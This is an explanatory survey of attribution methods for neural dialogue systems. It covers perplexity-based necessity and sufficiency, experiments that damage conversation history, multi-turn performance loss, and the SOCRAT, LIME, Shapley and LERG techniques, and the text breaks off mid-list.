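# Explaining the responses of neural dialogue systems: attribution to inputs and training data

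## How a dialogue model produces a response, and what it means for an input to drive it

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Early systems built their replies from hand-written rules, so a developer could explain a reply by looking up the rule that produced it. Neural dialogue systems have no such rules. Engineers call them end-to-end because a single network, trained on large amounts of text and conversation, takes in the conversation so far and produces the next response. Attribution methods try to explain a response by scoring how much each part of the conversation, or each training example, contributed to it. The meaning of these scores depends on how the system produces the response.

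### From conversation to response

The network handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. It generates a response one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text that the network takes in at the next step. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the response.

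*Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) studied encoder-decoder models, a common design at the time. An encoder turns the conversation history into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder generates the response from them. Some of the models were LSTMs, which process tokens one at a time and keep a running summary. Others were transformers, which use attention, where each position in the text draws on other positions according to computed weights. The models were small by present standards, with two layers each.

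Most chat models now have no separate encoder. In these decoder-only models, the conversation and the response form one sequence of tokens, and the same network processes both. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, for example, each message starts with a special marker and a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The input ends where the assistant's next message should begin, and the model continues from there.

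The arithmetic is the same for both designs. Write x for the conversation and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the m tokens of the response. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already written. Once it has written "thank", "you" is close to certain whatever the user wrote, so it would be odd to give the user's words much credit for it.

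Multiplying many numbers below one gives a vanishingly small result, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logs of its token probabilities. Averaging over the tokens, flipping the sign and undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity:

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/m) × log P(y | x))

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Sankar and colleagues report that, on undamaged conversations, their models had perplexities between 1.06 and 1.28 on bAbI, a synthetic set of restaurant bookings, so almost every token was predictable. The range was about 29 to 33 on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and about 41 to 43 on the small talk of Persona-Chat.

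### What counts as input

For the chatbots of 2019, x was little more than the list of earlier utterances. A user of a current system sees only part of x. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's message as a small part of what reaches the model. Much of the rest comes from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), memory saved in earlier sessions, and instruction files in the user's project. *LMLineage* (2026), a system for tracking where an agent's sentences come from, adds web content and knowledge bases to these sources. Agents also call tools, such as a weather service or a booking database, and the results are added to the row of tokens as further messages.

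Text in the context x does not necessarily affect the response. Anthropic deleted over 80 per cent of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. That result is an average over many tasks, so some individual responses may well have changed. Anthropic also found single requests that contained conflicting instructions, one to provide appropriate documentation and another not to write comments. The response then depends on how the model resolves the conflict, which separate scores for the two instructions would describe poorly.

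Some of a dialogue model's input is text the model generated earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) separates system and user turns, whose content comes from outside, from assistant turns, which the model generated. It puts tool results in a separate category because an outside program writes them in response to the model's request. When an assistant turn summarises an earlier document, that turn may be the immediate cause of a later response, while the document is the original source of the information.

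The model also takes as input the response tokens it has already written, and in reasoning models these include text that the user may never see. The gpt-oss models, for example, write a chain of thought before the final answer. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to drop the chain of thought from later turns once the answer is complete, but to keep it when the model has paused for a tool result. Someone who reconstructs x from the visible transcript can therefore miss the text that led most directly to the answer.

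Before computing attribution scores, a researcher has to choose a target to explain and the units of input to score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both choices as open difficulties for language models. The target might be one token, a whole sequence or the correctness of an answer, and the units might be anything from fragments of words to documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls each unit a source and mostly uses sentences. It can also explain a single statement within a response, using the probability of the statement's tokens given the context, the query and the response up to that point. Because this holds the earlier part of the response fixed, a document that determined the first sentence can get little credit for a second sentence that follows from the first.

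### Cause, support and training

Asking where a response came from may mean asking which inputs caused it, which inputs support its content, or which training examples made the model respond that way. Papers also use the same term for different kinds of attribution. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, use "corroborative" for sources that support an output and "contributive" for training examples that influenced it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted both terms a year later but apply "contributive" to parts of the context that caused a statement. A paper on "contributive attribution" may therefore be about the prompt or the training set.

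A sentence in a document can cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads the sentence and produces a false statement. A document can also support a statement that it did not cause. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from what it learned in training, and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document did not affect the answer. They call this post-rationalisation, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and causally affected it. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations did not meet the causal condition.

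Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the passage about the actor. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary. Citations moved this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words the rate is zero by construction, because the model had not cited the passage they were added to for that claim.

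Pasting in four words changed the model's citation but not its answer, so the citation is poor evidence of what caused the answer. The test is indirect, though. It doesn't establish whether the model used the passage it originally cited. Also, the altered summary mentions the Joker and now ends with the actor's name, so a lenient reader could argue that it now supports the answer a little.

A passage can also support a response but receive a causal score near zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page stating that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the page changes nothing, so the page scores near zero. They count this as a failure of the attribution methods. It is arguably the right answer to the causal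 question, since the page made no difference, and it misleads only readers who treat the score as a measure of support. A harder case is that the model may have used the page but would have relied on its training if the page had been missing. Deletion cannot distinguish this from a case where the page played no part.

The third question is how the model came to be the way it is. Pre-training adjusts the network to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning trains it further on example conversations, so that it learns to take its turn in a dialogue. Preference training then adjusts it using people's judgements of its responses or automatic rewards. An example from any of these stages may have shaped a given response.

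Training examples can also influence a response without supporting what it says. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for training data attribution sometimes flag examples whose content is irrelevant to the output. The last stage of training does not necessarily make a response depend more on the material that supports it. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. None of them was clearly better than the base model at resisting the planted words, and the test would very probably have detected a change of seven percentage points.

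*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution to inputs, to training data, and to neurons or layers inside the network all share core techniques. The mathematics may be shared, but the answers are not interchangeable. A developer who learns which sentence in the prompt caused a bad response can delete that sentence, while one who learns which training examples caused it has to consider retraining.

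### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They note that earlier work often conflated the two, and argue that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, since anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

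Measuring whether explanations help people do a task does not avoid this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model works.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, which a critic can always find. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, shows that this is far from settled. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect and rests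 on assumptions, and different tests can disagree. Sun also compared several kinds of highlighted-text explanation and found that the kind with the best results on most measures traded off one test of faithfulness against agreement with human annotators, so an attribution that looks right to a person may not reflect how the model reached its response.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The usual stand-ins work by deletion. Take the set S of top-scored sources. S is necessary to the extent that the response becomes less likely when S goes, and sufficient to the extent that the response stays likely when only S remains. (Sun, like much of the literature on text classification, uses "comprehensiveness" for necessity.) Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, put both in terms of perplexity. Their formulas amount to

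necessity = PPL(y | x without S) / PPL(y | x)

sufficiency = PPL(y | S alone)

A high value is good for necessity and a low one for sufficiency. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the effect of removal as a drop in log-probability:

drop = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without S)

Suppose a user writes: "Rain is forecast for Saturday. We're hiking for six hours. What should I wear?" The model responds "Waterproof boots", which for simplicity counts as two tokens, and an attribution method gives its top score to the sentence about rain. With invented probabilities, and with the question itself left in place throughout, the test might come out like this:

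| Input | P("waterproof") | P("boots") after "waterproof" | P(response) | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1.67 |
| Rain sentence removed | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 5.00 |
| Only the rain sentence kept | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 2.00 |

Necessity is 5.00 / 1.67 = 3, so removing the sentence triples the perplexity. The drop in log-probability is 2.20, which is the natural logarithm of 3 multiplied by the number of tokens in the response, two. The two measures carry the same information, except that the drop is summed over tokens and so tends to be larger for longer responses. Sufficiency is 2.00, slightly above the full input's perplexity of 1.67. The token columns show a difference that isn't visible in the totals, which is that the forecast matters a great deal for "waterproof" and hardly at all for "boots".

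Neither measure is enough alone. If the system prompt had also contained the forecast, deleting the user's sentence would have changed little, even though that sentence would still have been sufficient by itself. Trinh and colleagues found this pattern when they expressed both measures as shares of the accuracy that the model gains from having the full context. For one attribution method, TokenShapley, on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, the top-ranked segment alone recovered 46 per cent of that gain, yet removing it reduced the gain by only 6 per cent. When an answer needs two facts from different places, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Deletion can also leave behind text unlike anything in the model's training data, a weakness that all such tests share.

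### Why a reply is harder to explain than a label or a translation

A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two possible outputs, so explaining why it chose "positive" also explains why it didn't choose "negative". A translation has far more possible outputs, but nearly every word in it has a counterpart in the original, and a researcher can check whether an attribution finds it. Dialogue has neither a small set of outputs nor these word-level counterparts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and quite a few of them would be acceptable replies to a greeting. Tuan and colleagues give the example of "How are you today?" and the answer "Good. Thank you for asking." No word in the answer translates a word in the question, but "good" clearly answers "how are you".

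A dialogue model samples its response from a probability distribution, so another run might give a different one, which makes it unclear which response to explain. Tuan and colleagues, whose method LERG fits a simple model to the effects of changing the input, avoid this randomness by scoring the reference response, the one that a person gave in the dataset. Their scores therefore describe how the input makes a human reply more or less likely, and the system might never have produced that reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score the response that the model generated, which is closer to what a puzzled user wants explained.

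The log-probability of a response measures how likely the model is to produce that exact string of words. Removing a sentence from the conversation might shift the model from "Good, thank you" to "Fine, thanks", which would lower the log-probability of the original response even though the two replies mean the same thing. Trinh and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring whether answers are correct, but this doesn't work for small talk, which has no correct answer to check against.

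## Experiments that damage the conversation history

If a response depends on part of the conversation, damaging that part should make the response less likely. Researchers can check this across a whole test set without explaining any particular response. In 2019, Sankar and colleagues trained small dialogue models on intact conversations, damaged the histories only at test time, and measured how much the perplexity of the reference response rose.

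### Scrambled histories

They compared a plain LSTM, an LSTM whose decoder uses attention, and a transformer. Besides bAbI, DailyDialog and Persona-Chat, they used MutualFriends, in which two people each have a list of friends and chat to find out which friend they share. They damaged each history in ten ways, one at a time. Five affect whole utterances: keeping only the last one, dropping the first, dropping the last, shuffling them, and reversing their order. The other five affect the words within every utterance: shuffling them, reversing them, dropping 30 per cent at random, dropping all the nouns, and dropping all the verbs. The table gives the perplexity on undamaged histories, then the average rise over five runs for four of the ten types of damage.

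| Dataset and model | Undamaged | Only last utterance kept | Last utterance dropped | Utterances shuffled | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, LSTM | 32.90 | 1.70 | 5.08 | 3.35 | 3.37 |
| DailyDialog, LSTM with attention | 29.65 | 4.76 | 4.84 | 2.54 | 2.82 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | 3.28 | 2.43 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Persona-Chat, LSTM | 43.24 | 3.27 | 6.10 | 6.29 | 1.29 |
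| Persona-Chat, LSTM with attention | 42.90 | 4.44 | 5.58 | 6.70 | 2.03 |
| Persona-Chat, transformer | 40.78 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM | 14.17 | 1.44 | 0.76 | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM with attention | 10.60 | 32.13 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 2.35 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | 20.11 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| bAbI, LSTM | 1.28 | 1.31 | 4.28 | 43.61 | 0.09 |
| bAbI, LSTM with attention | 1.06 | 9.14 | 6.75 | 41.21 | 0.25 |
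| bAbI, transformer | 1.07 | 4.06 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

On DailyDialog, shuffling the words barely affected the transformer, raising its perplexity by 0.15 (0.5 per cent), compared with 3.37 (10 per cent) for the plain LSTM. Sankar and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have learned something like a bag of words, a representation that captures which words occur but not their order. Dropping all the nouns had a larger effect, raising the transformer's perplexity on the same dataset by 2.60.

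The LSTMs sometimes ignored word order too. In one DailyDialog conversation, a customer asks where the Chinese-style clothing is, wants to buy a silk coat, and hears that everything is handmade. The LSTM with attention responded "How much is it?" It gave the same response after the researchers scrambled the words within every utterance, so that the conversation opened with "I afternoon help you Good?! Can".

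Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models leave much of the available information unused. Results on two of the datasets complicate this conclusion. On one of them, MutualFriends, keeping only the last utterance roughly tripled the transformer's perplexity and quadrupled the perplexity of the LSTM with attention. The plain LSTM's perplexity rose little, but it was higher to begin with, so the model had probably never made much use of the earlier utterances.

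On bAbI, shuffling the utterances raised the perplexity of both LSTMs from just above 1 to more than 40. The transformer's perplexity rose by only 0.38, but it started at 1.07, so this was a 36 per cent increase. That is more than three times the proportional increase that shuffling words caused for the plain LSTM on DailyDialog.

### What a small rise can mean

The paper's argument assumes that if destroying a kind of information hardly changes a model's predictions, the model makes minimal use of it. But a small change can have other causes.

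The task may not need the lost information. In much small talk, a person who had heard only the last utterance might well give the same reply. When the transformer received only the last utterance, its perplexity rose by 1.90 on Persona-Chat and by 20.11 on MutualFriends, where nobody can identify the shared friend without the earlier messages.

The scoring also understates the effect of damaging the history. Some tokens of the reference response can be predicted almost entirely from the response tokens before them, so averaging over all tokens makes the history look less important than it was for the others. The model's own response could also change completely while the human reference response stays about as unlikely as before.

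Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, argue that a dull reply such as "I don't know" has little to do with the history, so only a specific reply should become much less likely when the history is damaged. Their training method, based on this idea, rewards a response according to its drop in log-probability under damage and penalises the model when the drop is too small. With this method, the average rise in a transformer's perplexity under damage on DailyDialog went from 2.71 to 3.69, though the figures varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.65). They also trained the model on the same kinds of damage that they tested it on, so it may partly have learned to recognise scrambled text.

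The 2019 models were also small. The transformer had two layers because a larger one overfitted, meaning it learned the training conversations too closely to do well on new ones. The scrambled histories also looked like nothing in the training data, so even a large rise in perplexity is an imperfect measure of lost information. The safest conclusion is only that small models, trained from scratch on roughly ten thousand conversations, predicted human small talk nearly as well from the last utterance as from the whole history.

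### Speech-recognition errors

Speech recognition errors damage conversations in a more natural way. In *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2020) tested TransferTransfo, a chatbot that Hugging Face made by fine-tuning the pre-trained language model GPT on dialogue. They had people read 80 written conversations aloud, transcribed the recordings automatically, and gave the chatbot the transcripts. One user's remark about "$110 million" and "a ton of money" came out as "hungry and 10 medium. That is a tongue off money", and the chatbot responded with a question about food.

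On one of the two test sets, the errors raised the perplexity of the reference response from 17.4 to 19.0. The chatbot's accuracy at picking the human reply out of five candidates fell from 76.3 to 65.6 per cent. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the chatbot very sensitive to the errors, and contrast this with the insensitivity that Sankar and colleagues found when the damage was unrealistic.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Perplexity rose by 9 per cent, about as much as it did for the plain LSTM on DailyDialog when words were shuffled. The large change was the fall in selection accuracy, which Sankar and colleagues did not measure. Recognition errors also replace words, whereas shuffling keeps them all. Although the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on longer histories, they gave it only the user's last turn at test time. The errors therefore affected its entire input, and the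 experiment does not show how it used earlier turns.

### History that arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split each instruction from existing benchmarks into "shards", short messages that together contain the same information. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

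The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, from writing Python code to summarising documents, with ten simulated conversations for each instruction and setting. Scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the model received the shards one at a time than when it received the original instruction. With all the shards in a single message, scores were 95.1 per cent of the original level, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

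Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared the best runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with the worst (the 10th). The best runs scored 16 per cent lower than with the full instruction, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, because one different token in an early turn can change everything that follows. The models' answers also depended too much on the first and last turns and too little on those in the middle.

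The first version of the paper, which Laban and colleagues released in 2025, reports two further results that help locate the problem. Splitting a translation task into turns of two new sentences each did not hurt the performance of either model they tested. A model can translate sentence by sentence, so a new message rarely forces it to revise its earlier work. In the other experiment, the user repeated all the earlier shards in every message. The last message therefore contained everything the model needed, yet GPT-4o averaged 65.3 on four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same shards in a fresh conversation. Missing information can't explain that difference, so the earlier conversation is the likely cause.

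Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss fell to 33 per cent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. Models also struggle when simulated users change their request partway through. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to roughly 30 per cent. Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task given piecemeal as they would if they saw it all at once. The models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. This training aims to make models react less to how the same information is spread over the history, whereas Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained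 a model to react more to changes in its history.

Scores can fall in later turns for reasons other than poor handling of history. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to models misreading what users want, not to a lack of capability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) points out that splitting a question also changes what the search finds in systems that look up documents. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that opening requests score 2 to 16 points higher than second follow-ups, but warns that its automated judge isn't shown the tool results from earlier subtasks. Some of the decline could therefore come from the judge.

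The nearest modern equivalent to shuffling utterances is a secondary result in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026). On synthetic dialogues, reordering the turns changed between 8.5 and 18.5 per cent of two Gemini models' answers, as scored by exact match. On other dialogue sets, where a language model judged whether the content of the answers had changed, the figure was 50 to 85 per cent. The difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap. It is also hard to say how much of the higher figure is due to order without knowing how often answers change when the order stays the same.

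### The model's own replies

Much of a long conversation is text that the model wrote, so researchers have tried removing it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chats with four models, including GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better responses than keeping the full text. Keeping only the last exchange often worked as well as keeping the full history, while deleting the whole history clearly made responses worse. This is consistent with how people chat, since 36.4 per cent of later user messages made sense on their own.

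A model's earlier replies can cause errors in its later ones. One user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code that didn't belong, which introduced a bug. When the UMAP reply was left out of the conversation, the model wrote correct code. An automated judge found carry-over of this general kind in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3 per cent).

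Huang and colleagues then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the responses in the three most common categories of carry-over. The carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies matters more than the length of the context. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because replacing a reply also removes any mistake in it that could carry over.

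Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on 48 maths problems split across several user messages. Each model received the same user messages, with or without its own earlier replies. Keeping the replies cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 89.6 to 68.8 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 35.4 to 6.3 per cent. Llama-4 Scout also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information after it had everything, as if continuing its own pattern. Şenol doesn't attribute the effect to the content of the replies alone, because removing them also shortens the context and moves the user's messages closer together.

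Li, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed the length problem in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed 2,973 conversations from Laban's benchmark with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final response again. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the single word raised scores by 0.069, and repeating it to match the original reply's word count raised them by almost the same amount, 0.068.

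The overall average is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling other software. They fell by 0.133 on writing code, perhaps because later code builds on earlier drafts. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did worse overall without its own replies.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, regenerating everything after it. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one edit improved the outcome. On average, though, 57.6 per cent of the replies in a conversation could be replaced individually without changing the score. A reply's distance from the final request was almost unrelated to whether replacing it made a difference. Because a failed conversation may also improve by chance when rerun, they reran 40 conversations with and without the edits. The edits still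 improved the score by 0.085 on average.

### From averages to single responses

Of the replayed conversations, 1,924 had a final answer that was either right or wrong. Removing the model's replies from the history turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures. The success rate rose by less than six percentage points, but the outcome changed in 26 per cent of conversations. The average therefore greatly understates how often the history made a difference, and it does not show whether the history helped or hurt a given response.

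The same is true of the smallest numbers in the 2019 study. A rise in perplexity from 28.73 to 28.88 could mean that shuffling words made every response very slightly less likely. It could also mean that 99 responses in 100 stayed just as likely and the hundredth, if ten tokens long, became about 180 times less likely. Some responses may even have become more likely, offsetting drops in others.

A developer deciding whether to store full replies or summaries can reasonably rely on average effects, and an average effect clearly different from zero means that at least some responses changed. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) notes that finding out how the history affected one particular answer requires rerunning that conversation with and without the history. A single rerun may not be enough. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of their most influential edits three times each, with sampling randomness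 set to zero, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

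## Explaining one response by changing its input

Rerunning a conversation with and without its history shows whether the history affected the response, but not which part of it did. To find that part, researchers run the model on many altered versions of the input and use the results to score each part. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part at a time and scores it by how much the response's log-probability falls. It needs one run per part, and it scores redundant parts too low because deleting one leaves the other in place. Most methods therefore alter several parts at once and use statistics to separate their effects.

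### SOCRAT: paraphrasing the input

Deleting words leaves unnatural text, and a model may react to the odd wording as well as to the missing information. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, paraphrase the input instead. Their method, SOCRAT, needs only the text that the model returns for each paraphrase, without probabilities or access to the model's internals.

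The paraphrases come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a sentence into a vector and back. It assigns each sentence a small region of vectors, so SOCRAT can sample several vectors from it and decode each into a new sentence. From "Students said they looked forward to his class", mild sampling produced "Students said they looked forward to his history". Stronger sampling produced "What having they: visit to his language?", so the paraphrases can be as strange as text with words missing.

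The dialogue model then responds to every paraphrase. For each token yⱼ of the original response, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression that predicts whether yⱼ appears anywhere in the new response:

P(yⱼ appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼz₁ + … + θₙⱼzₙ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the paraphrase still contains the i-th token of the original input and 0 if it doesn't, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A large θᵢⱼ means yⱼ tends to appear when the i-th input token is present. The regression is Bayesian, so it also gives a range of uncertainty for each θᵢⱼ. This range matters because some words rarely change across the paraphrases, which makes their effects hard to estimate.

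The result is a dense set of links between input tokens and response tokens. To make it readable, SOCRAT divides the tokens into groups so that the links it cuts are as weak as possible, while allowing that some links may really be at the strong end of their range. Each group then explains part of the response by showing which input words go with which response words.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a pronunciation dictionary, where the correct links between letters and sounds are known. It came within ten percentage points of the error rate of a dedicated alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. They then used it to explain translations and a chatbot's responses, and to look for biases in translation systems, including a false association they had planted.

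Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the chatbot on about 14 million two-line exchanges from film subtitles and deliberately left it mediocre. Most of its responses were short and repetitive, but a few looked thoughtful. It responded "I don't know" to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?". In SOCRAT's analysis, which used 50 paraphrases of the question, only "What" and "you" had much influence on this response. They conclude that the chatbot had probably memorised a link between question words and stock answers. The model's attention weights showed a similar pattern.

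That conclusion is plausible, and it fits Zhou and colleagues' argument that dull replies have little to do with the dialogue history. But the method would have had trouble finding anything else. A chatbot that gives repetitive answers will produce "I" for many inputs, and a regression can't find the cause of something that barely varies. The regression also has no term for words that the paraphrases introduce. If "class" becomes "history" and the response changes, SOCRAT attributes the change to removing "class", when adding "history" may have caused it.

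### LIME and Shapley values

If a model's probabilities are available, the researcher can keep the response fixed and measure how likely it is under each altered input, rather than checking which words appear or disappear. Two older ideas, both widely used to explain classifiers, turn these measurements into scores.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in 2016. It fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the real model around one input. Suppose the input has n sources, and zᵢ is 1 if an altered version x̃ keeps source i and 0 if it drops it. LIME chooses the scores φ₁, …, φₙ that minimise the average of

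(P(y | x̃) − (φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ))²

over many altered versions, with versions close to the original counting for more. The score φᵢ is then the amount that source i adds to the surrogate's prediction.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In this case the members are sources, and the winnings v(S) are the probability, or log-probability, of the response when only the sources in S are present:

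φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S that does not contain source i. It equals the average rise in v when source i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the sources one by one.

Shapley values deal with repetition better than leave-one-out does. Suppose a user is planning a dinner and mentions in two separate turns that the guest is vegetarian. The model suggests mushroom risotto. With invented numbers, the response might have these log-probabilities:

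| Turns kept | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −1.0 | 0.37 |
| Either one alone | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| Neither | −5.0 | 0.007 |

Leave-one-out compares −1.0 with −1.2 and gives each turn a score of 0.2. Removing both turns makes the response about 55 times less likely, so these scores understate how much the guest's diet mattered. The Shapley value averages each turn's contribution over the two orders in which the turns can be added. A turn added first raises the log-probability from −5.0 to −1.2, a gain of 3.8, while a turn added second raises it by only 0.2. Each turn's score is the average, 2.0, and the two scores add up to 4.0, the full difference between having both turns and having neither.

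The same thing happens when the contributors are AI agents working in a team. In one case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference attribution gave two agents 3 and 11 points, whereas leave-one-out gave them 0 and 8. If every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out fails completely, because the clone can do the missing agent's work.

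The Shapley value of 2.0 can also mislead a developer, who might expect deleting one of the turns to lower the log-probability by 2.0, when it would fall by only 0.2. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of a single deletion, so it suits someone who wants to shorten a prompt. Explaining why the model suggested risotto requires something closer to the Shapley value, which divides the sources' combined effect among them.

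Exact Shapley values also require the model's probability for every possible subset of sources. That is about a million runs for 20 sources, and for a document of 98 sentences it is out of the question. In practice, researchers sample subsets, or use a result by Lundberg and Lee from 2017. They showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if each altered version with k of the n sources present has the weight

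(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of n. With ten sources, a version that keeps one source counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five. The regression pays most attention to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs, where the effect of a single source is easiest to see.

### LERG: one score for every pair of tokens

Tuan and colleagues adapted both ideas to dialogue in 2021. Their method, LERG, gives a score φᵢⱼ to every pair of an input token xᵢ and a response token yⱼ, so it can show that a particular word in a question led to a particular word in the reply.

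LIME and Shapley values both work with differences in probability. If they were applied directly to each response token, tokens that were probable to begin with, which include many function words, would dominate the explanation. For example, deleting an input word might lower the probability of one response token from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of another from 0.02 to 0.001. The first difference is 0.3 and the second only 0.019, although the second token has become 20 times less likely.

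LERG has two variants, and both measure change relative to the original probability. LERG_L is LIME with a ratio in place of the raw probability. For each response token, it minimises the average of

( P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) / P(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) − (φ₁ⱼz₁ + … + φₙⱼzₙ) )²

LERG_S is a sampled Shapley value with log-probabilities:

φᵢⱼ = average of [ log P(yⱼ | x̃ ∪ {xᵢ}, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) ]

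where x̃ ranges over altered inputs that lack xᵢ. On this scale the two tokens in the example change by 0.4 and 3.0, so the ranking is reversed. Logarithms also make the scores add up. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, summing φᵢⱼ over j gives a score for the input token's effect on the whole response.

Tuan and colleagues argue that explanations of dialogue should have three properties:

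- **Unbiased approximation:** all the scores together should add up to roughly log P(y | x) − log P(y), the difference between the response's log-probability with the input and without it.
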